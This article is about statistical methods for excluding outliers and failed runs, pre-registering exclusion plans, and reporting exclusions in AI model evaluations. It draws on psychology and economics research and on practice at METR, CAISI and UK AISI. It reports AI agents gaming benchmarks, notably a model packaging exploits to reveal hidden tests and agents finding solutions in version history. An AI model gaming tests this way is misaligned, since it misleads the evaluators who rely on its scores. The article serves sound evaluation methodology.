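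Simmons and colleagues use the treatment of outlying reaction times as an example of ambiguity. In roughly 30 articles from one journal, they found that some researchers dropped the fastest 2.5% of responses, while others dropped those under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. The limit for "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Any of these cutoffs might be reasonable, so a researcher could defend whichever one gave the best result.

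The researchers then simulated experiments with 20 people in each of two groups. Both groups came from the same normal distribution, so a test at the 5% level should have found a difference in 5% of experiments. They drew 15,000 samples and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant:

| Choice open to the researcher | False positives |
|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
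| Add ten people per group if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two or all three | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Simmons and colleagues list dropping individual outliers as one of several choices, beyond the four, that could raise the rate further.

They also tried these methods on real people. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then gave their dates of birth. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles were on average nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.04).

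Evaluators of AI models have similar choices, such as rerunning a benchmark until a new model's lead becomes significant. In another simulation, a researcher started with ten people per group, added one person to each group at a time, tested after each addition, and stopped at a significant result or at 50 people per group. This produced false positives 22% of the time.

Bakker and Wicherts (2014), in *Outlier removal, sum scores, and the inflation of the type I error*, simulated excluding outliers from scores like those from psychological tests and questionnaires. Dropping scores more than two standard deviations from the mean produced false-positive rates above 20% on a short, difficult test. The increase was particularly severe when researchers could change the cutoff after seeing how it affected the result. Fixing the cutoff in advance would not have solved the whole problem, because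 a fixed cutoff also raised the false-positive rate.

### Fixed rules that still fail

Researchers comparing two groups can calculate the cutoffs for excluding outliers separately for each group or from all the scores together. André (2022), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, found both methods in wide use and showed that separate cutoffs cause an unacceptable number of false positives. Separate cutoffs treat the groups as different, which contradicts the significance test's starting assumption that they don't differ. André therefore recommended exclusion rules that ignore which group a score came from.

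In *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, Karch (2024) repeated most of André's design but added a real difference between the groups. The simulations covered three kinds of distribution, three ways of identifying outliers and three cutoffs, with 100,000 datasets for each combination. With no exclusions, 95% intervals had coverage of 93% to 96%. Coverage was usually much lower when outliers were excluded using cutoffs calculated from all the scores together.

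In one case, the scores were normal, the sample size was 250, and the true difference was 0.8 standard deviations. Excluding scores more than two standard deviations from the pooled mean shrank the estimated difference by 18%, and the confidence intervals contained the true difference only 56% of the time. For two AI models whose scores each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the same rule would shrink a true lead of 8 points to about 6.5. The lead shrinks because the upper cutoff removes mostly the better model's best scores and the lower cutoff removes mostly the weaker model's worst.

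Larger samples made the intervals less reliable because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. In one set of simulations with skewed scores, coverage fell from 86% with the smallest sample to zero with the largest.

Pooled cutoffs can also create a difference where none exists. Karch gave two groups the same mean but made one group's variance four times as large. With skewed scores, a sample size of 250 and a cutoff at three standard deviations, the test found a false difference 61% of the time. André had tested only groups with identical distributions, where pooled cutoffs don't cause this problem. Unequal variance matters for AI models because some are much less consistent than others.

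Another reply to André, *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, defends separate cutoffs for cases where pooled ones would make selection bias worse. On this view, researchers can't choose a rule until they know how the bad data arise.

Karch recommends correcting or deleting values that are clearly erroneous, whether or not they are outliers, and using robust methods for the rest. Like Bakker and Wicherts, Karch favours the Yuen-Welch test, which compares two trimmed means using a suitable standard error. This approach also seems best for benchmark scores if the evaluators want to compare typical performance.

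### What pre-registration settles

In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) look back on their earlier paper and emphasize pre-registering analyses. Pre-registration removes the opportunity to choose a rule that suits the scores. In the example with ten irregularities, either fixed policy would have restored coverage to 95%.

Registering a bad exclusion rule in advance doesn't improve it. If evaluators register that they will drop timeouts, the model in the earlier example still scores 75% instead of 60%. If they register a two-standard-deviation cutoff, the naive interval still has about 89% coverage when scores are normally distributed. Evaluators still have to choose the right target quantity and a standard error that suits the rule.

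*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls pre-registration best practice. The network is made up of government evaluators from nine countries, including the US and UK, and from the European Union. Under the paper's definition of pre-registration, evaluators document, review and approve the experiments and draft reports before they start setting up the model for testing.

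Under that definition, the plan can stay inside the organisation, so outsiders can't check whether it changed. Publishing it would solve this but might reveal how the evaluators detect cheating. They can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code computed from its text. When they release the plan later, anyone can recompute the code to check that the text hasn't changed.

No plan covers everything. Sarfati and Vilfort (2026), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, mention a 50-page paper on a health insurance experiment in Oregon whose plan ran to 159 pages. The researchers later registered ten more plans, totalling 368 pages, as they collected new data and studied new outcomes. Evaluators with a few weeks to test a model will also meet something they didn't foresee.

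### Departures from the plan

Economists disagree about how to handle departures from a plan. Sarfati and Vilfort cite a 2023 survey in which 83% of experimental economists accepted such departures if researchers disclosed them, and 74% wanted clearer norms. Readers learn from disclosure that a result was unplanned, but not how much wider its interval should be.

Sarfati and Vilfort treat a departure from the plan as selective reporting. Researchers always report the planned result, so its interval needs no correction. They report the unplanned result or not depending on the data, so they should state which datasets would lead them to report it. Sarfati and Vilfort call these datasets the deviation set. It corresponds to the selection event for dropped runs, and the corrected interval comes from the same truncated normal distribution.

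Their main example is a study of sleep among low-income workers in Chennai. The researchers had planned to estimate the effects of two treatments for night sleep, a daytime nap, and each combination. After seeing that naps seemed to help and the night treatments didn't, they combined groups to get a more precise estimate for naps. The ordinary 95% interval for the effect of naps on an index of work, well-being and cognition was 0.031 to 0.182.

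Sarfati and Vilfort turned the researchers' stated reasons into conditions on the data:

| Conditions for combining the groups | Corrected interval |
|---|---|
| Adding a night treatment to naps made no significant difference | 0.031 to 0.182 |
| The same, and neither night treatment had a significant effect alone | −0.0001 to 0.184 |
| Both of these, and naps alone had a significant effect | −0.0001 to 0.184 |

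The first condition changed nothing because the data met it easily. The second condition mattered because one night treatment came much closer to having a significant effect. With a 5% significance level for each condition, the corrected interval just includes zero. If the second condition used a 1% level, the interval would be 0.025 to 0.182, and with a 10% level it would be −0.041 to 0.186. Whether the study shows a clear benefit from naps therefore depends on a cutoff that its researchers hadn't specified in advance.

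The same method can correct an evaluation score for an unplanned exclusion. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 independent tasks and notice an irregularity in 100 of the runs. The other 900 have a pass rate of 62%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The evaluators admit that they would drop the 100 only if this raised the score, which happens only if the kept runs have a higher pass rate than the dropped ones. The correction therefore cuts off the normal distribution at the dropped runs' pass rate:

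| Pass rate of the 100 dropped runs | Rise in score | Naive interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 2.0 points | 58.8% to 65.2% | 58.8% to 65.2% |
| 58% | 0.4 points | 58.8% to 65.2% | 58.5% to 65.2% |
| 61% | 0.1 points | 58.8% to 65.2% | 52.1% to 65.0% |

As with dropped outliers, the correction is largest when the data barely triggered the exclusion. In the bottom row, reporting the planned score of 61.9%, with an interval of 58.9% to 64.9%, would be much more useful. In the top row, the interval needs no correction, but it is valid only for the kind of run that the new rule keeps. If the irregularity occurs mostly on hard tasks, the evaluators have changed the quantity they are estimating.

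### Departures that need no correction

The usual interval is also valid if the researchers' reason for departing from their plan had nothing to do with the new estimate. Sarfati and Vilfort describe two such cases. In one, the researchers would have reported the unplanned result whatever the data showed, perhaps because they had made a mistake in the plan or learned of a better method. In the other, the decision depended on data that were independent of the new estimate, such as a pilot study with different people.

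They also mention an experiment that a lightning strike disrupted. Because the strike was unrelated to the results, the usual interval remained valid, but it may have applied to a different group of people from the one the researchers had planned to study. The same reasoning applies to an evaluation that loses a server halfway through.

A correction can depend on the data even when it fixes a real mistake. Suppose evaluators discover a bug in the grader because a score looked too low, and they would not have checked a higher score. This problem doesn't arise if another laboratory reports the bug for its own reasons, or if the evaluators find it in a check they always make.

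All of this depends on researchers describing the deviation set truthfully. Sarfati and Vilfort prove that no useful method can guarantee coverage if researchers may state any deviation set they like. When the only doubt is about the exact cutoff, they suggest recalculating the interval for a range of plausible cutoffs and checking whether the conclusion still holds. Researchers need to describe only the reason that applied, not every reason that might have, provided the possible reasons don't overlap and the researchers would have described this one in the same way for any data that met it.

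### A model exclusion plan

Suppose evaluators are about to test several AI agents on 200 tasks, with six runs per task. Their plan could begin by defining the target quantity as each agent's average pass rate on tasks of this kind, counting every task equally. It would also specify the prompt, tools and time limits, and define a pass as solving the task without breaking its written rules.

It would then assign a treatment to each kind of problem:

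| What happened | Treatment in the main result |
|---|---|
| Documented fault outside the agent's control | Rerun under the same configuration, up to three times |
| Same fault in all three reruns | Leave unscored and report worst-case bounds |
| Timeout, exhausted budget or refusal | Count as a failure |
| Confirmed cheating | Count as a failure |
| Unreadable verdict from the grader | Grade again, then have a person decide |
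| Broken task or open loophole | Repair the task and replace every agent's runs on it |
| Unusual score with no known fault | Keep |
| Anything else | Keep the score and also report the result without the run |

The evaluators keep a rerun's score whether it is higher or lower than expected. They average the scores within each task before averaging across tasks, and their bootstrap resamples whole tasks. If a later decision to repair a task depends on the results, they treat the repair as a departure from the plan and also report the score on the original tasks.

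The last row of the table, which keeps the run by default, matters most for unforeseen problems. It stops evaluators from raising the main score by inventing a new reason to drop failures. This default will sometimes leave a spoiled run in the average, but the second result shows how much difference that makes. For a dangerous capability, evaluators should also report the upper bound.

Reviewers should not know which agent produced a run, because that knowledge could bias which failures they exclude. If two agents each pass 60 of 100 runs, and reviewers exclude four of one agent's failures but only two of the other's, the first agent scores 62.5% and the second 61.2%. To hide the agents' identities, someone outside the review team can remove the names, shuffle the transcripts and keep the list that matches transcripts to agents. Two reviewers classify each run separately, a third settles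 disagreements, and nobody on the team sees the list until the classifications are final.

Reviewers checking for equipment faults shouldn't see the run's score. Those looking for cheating may need the score, but evaluators can still hide the agent's identity and have these reviewers check both passing and failing runs. Reviewers may recognise the model anyway if it mentions its own name or has a distinctive style.

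The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs and anomalous outputs. This is a good way to find bugs in a trial run, but in the scored runs it could introduce the same bias as any other search that focuses on failures. Evaluators should therefore check the passing runs for any fault they find and treat those runs the same way.

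### Where the plan comes under strain

New kinds of cheating are the hardest to plan for. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had packaged exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. A rule that only listed known tricks might not have covered this. A broader definition of cheating works better, and so do task rules that state what counts as a solution. For instance, CAISI's revised prompt for CVE-Bench requires the agent to exploit a particular vulnerability, so an attempt fails if it produces the required outcome another way, such as with a generic denial-of-service attack.

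Reviewers still have to decide whether a new trick fits the definition. They should do so from a description of the trick, before they learn how many passes each agent would lose. They can then search every agent's runs for it. If the task rules were unclear, they can follow the plan's default and report both results.

Short testing periods make careful review difficult. UK AISI warns that faster release schedules may pressure outside evaluators to move too quickly for the checks that reliable results require. A standing plan saves time because evaluators can reuse it for each new model. It should also specify what to do if they can't finish the review.

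The best fallback is to review a random sample. Suppose 720 of 1,200 runs passed, and reviewers have time to check 150 of those passes, chosen at random. They find cheating in six, or 4%. Counting cheating as failure lowers the estimated score from 60% to 57.6%. The Wilson interval for the share of passes with cheating is 1.8% to 8.5%, which puts the score for these 1,200 runs between 54.9% and 58.9%. The evaluators still need to add the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and from luck. If they had checked the 150 most suspicious passes, they would probably have found more cheating but couldn't have estimated how much they had missed.

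Evaluators often improve their cheating detectors on the transcripts they are about to score. CAISI refined its detector on the old logs it was searching, looking especially at cases where its AI reviewers disagreed. That was sensible for a search, but in a new evaluation it would let the evaluators adjust the rule to the results. They might stop refining the detector when the remaining flags seemed reasonable, and whether the flags seemed reasonable could depend on how they changed the score.

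Revising the detector's instructions to remove known false flags would also make it look too accurate. If reviewers find 20 false flags and revise the instructions until all 20 disappear, the detector has no known false flags left in those transcripts, but it will probably still produce some in new ones. CAISI stores its human labels for reuse in validation, and evaluators could reserve some of those labels for a final test, without using them in the revisions.

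The International Network recommends keeping the data for adjusting prompts and settings apart from the data for the reported score. It suggests starting with two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation, although it notes that the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages. Splitting the data this way for detectors would prevent the problem but could make the score less precise, since scoring only a quarter of the tasks doubles the standard error. Evaluators can usually avoid that loss of precision by refining the detector on older models' transcripts and freezing it before they test the new model, but the new model may cheat differently.

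Private pilot runs can undermine a plan even if the evaluators later follow it exactly. Suppose a model's chances of passing 200 tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its developer runs each task once in private, then registers a plan that omits 20 of the failed tasks as unreliable. The model's average chance of passing is 50% across all 200 tasks but only 33% on the tasks it failed, so omitting 20 of those raises the average to 51.9%. The expected score is therefore 1.9 percentage points too high for the original benchmark, even though every published run comes after the plan.

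A pilot on separate tasks avoids this. So does a pilot run on the same tasks to fix equipment, if its results can't affect which tasks the evaluators keep. The International Network advises tagging each log as debugging, development or final test, which makes the history easier to audit.

But a time stamp proves only that the plan existed on a certain date, not that nobody had already run the model. Outside evaluators can offer better evidence if they register the plan before the developer gives them access, as the International Network's definition implies. A company that tests its own model already has access, so readers have to trust its account of earlier runs or ask an outsider to inspect the logs.

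### Which rules evaluators have already fixed

METR has a standing rule for the most contentious case, cheating, which it counts as failure. Readers can therefore tell which of Sol's three figures comes from the method METR would have used for any other model. The rule doesn't specify how to detect cheating, and METR warned that Sol's result depended heavily on both how cheating was detected and how it was scored.

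A standing rule is also useful when the developer has some control over publication. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's report on Sol. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions and that both organizations understood it to be about confidential information. If METR had decided how to treat cheating just for this model, readers would have had more reason to wonder whether OpenAI influenced the decision.

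Other fixed practices include UK AISI's manual review of transcripts, the treatment of failed runs in InfraBench and Async-RBench, and MLPerf's trimming. CAISI's guidance on cheating is less fixed because it depends on how common the cheating is.

These are mostly standing rules rather than plans registered for a particular evaluation. Public, time-stamped exclusion plans for AI capability tests still seem rare. For routine evaluations, a dated standing rule gives much of the same protection if evaluators publish every change to it and rescore older models when comparing them with new ones.

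### What to report

Exclusions can also go unreported in psychology articles. Bakker and Wicherts (2014), in *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors and Quality*, looked at articles that didn't mention removing any data. In 41% of them, the reported sample size didn't match the degrees of freedom in a *t* test, which depend on how many observations the researchers analysed. Some of those researchers had probably excluded data without saying so.

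An evaluation report should therefore account for every planned run. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 independent tasks once each, under rules like those in the model plan. The report could include this table:

| Outcome | Runs | Passes | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problem found | 900 | 556 | Keep |
| Outage, then a completed rerun | 36 | 21 | Use the rerun's score |
| Outage, with no completed rerun | 4 | Unknown | Leave unscored |
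| Timeout | 30 | 0 | Count as failures |
| Confirmed cheating | 20 | 20 | Count as failures |
| Unforeseen clock error | 10 | 3 | Keep |

The column of passes is as important as the column of runs because it shows that all the cheating runs had passed and that the clock error mostly affected failures. The evaluators should also report the total number of reruns, because a completed rerun may have followed one failed attempt or three.

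Simmons and colleagues ask researchers who eliminate observations to report the results with those observations included. Evaluators can go further and give an interval for each plausible treatment:

| Treatment | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Planned treatment | 58.2% | 55.2% to 61.3% |
| Discard cheating runs | 59.4% | 56.3% to 62.5% |
| Count cheating runs as passes | 60.2% | 57.2% to 63.3% |
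| Discard timeouts | 60.0% | 57.0% to 63.1% |
| Discard runs with the clock error | 58.5% | 55.4% to 61.6% |
| Allow any result for the four unscored runs | 58.0% to 58.4% | 54.9% to 61.5% |

Each row changes one treatment and otherwise follows the plan. Labelling the planned result as the main one prevents a company from presenting 60.2% as the score the evaluators had planned to report. In the row for the clock error, the evaluators should also state that the exclusion was unplanned and why they checked the clocks.

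Current guidance for AI evaluations covers some of this. CAISI drafted NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, and CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The International Network's document, which builds on that draft, recommends that evaluators report uncertainty, keep full logs and document problems and any fixes, but it doesn't recommend reporting how many runs were excluded for each reason.

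NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist with questions about error bars and the sources of variation they cover. NeurIPS also asks them to disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on failed or preliminary ones, which could reveal unreported pilot runs. The checklist has no separate question about runs that authors left out of a score.

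Clinical trials have a stricter convention. Under CONSORT, a reporting guideline for randomised trials, researchers publish a flow diagram showing how many patients they assessed, assigned to each treatment, followed up and analysed, with reasons for the losses. A similar diagram for each AI model would show whether evaluators had excluded far more runs for one model than for another.

Publishing the transcripts as well would let other people apply a different rule. After someone discovered that agents could find solutions in a project's version history, other users checked the public logs from the SWE-bench leaderboard to see how much this had affected the rankings. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that those evaluators had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents had been online.
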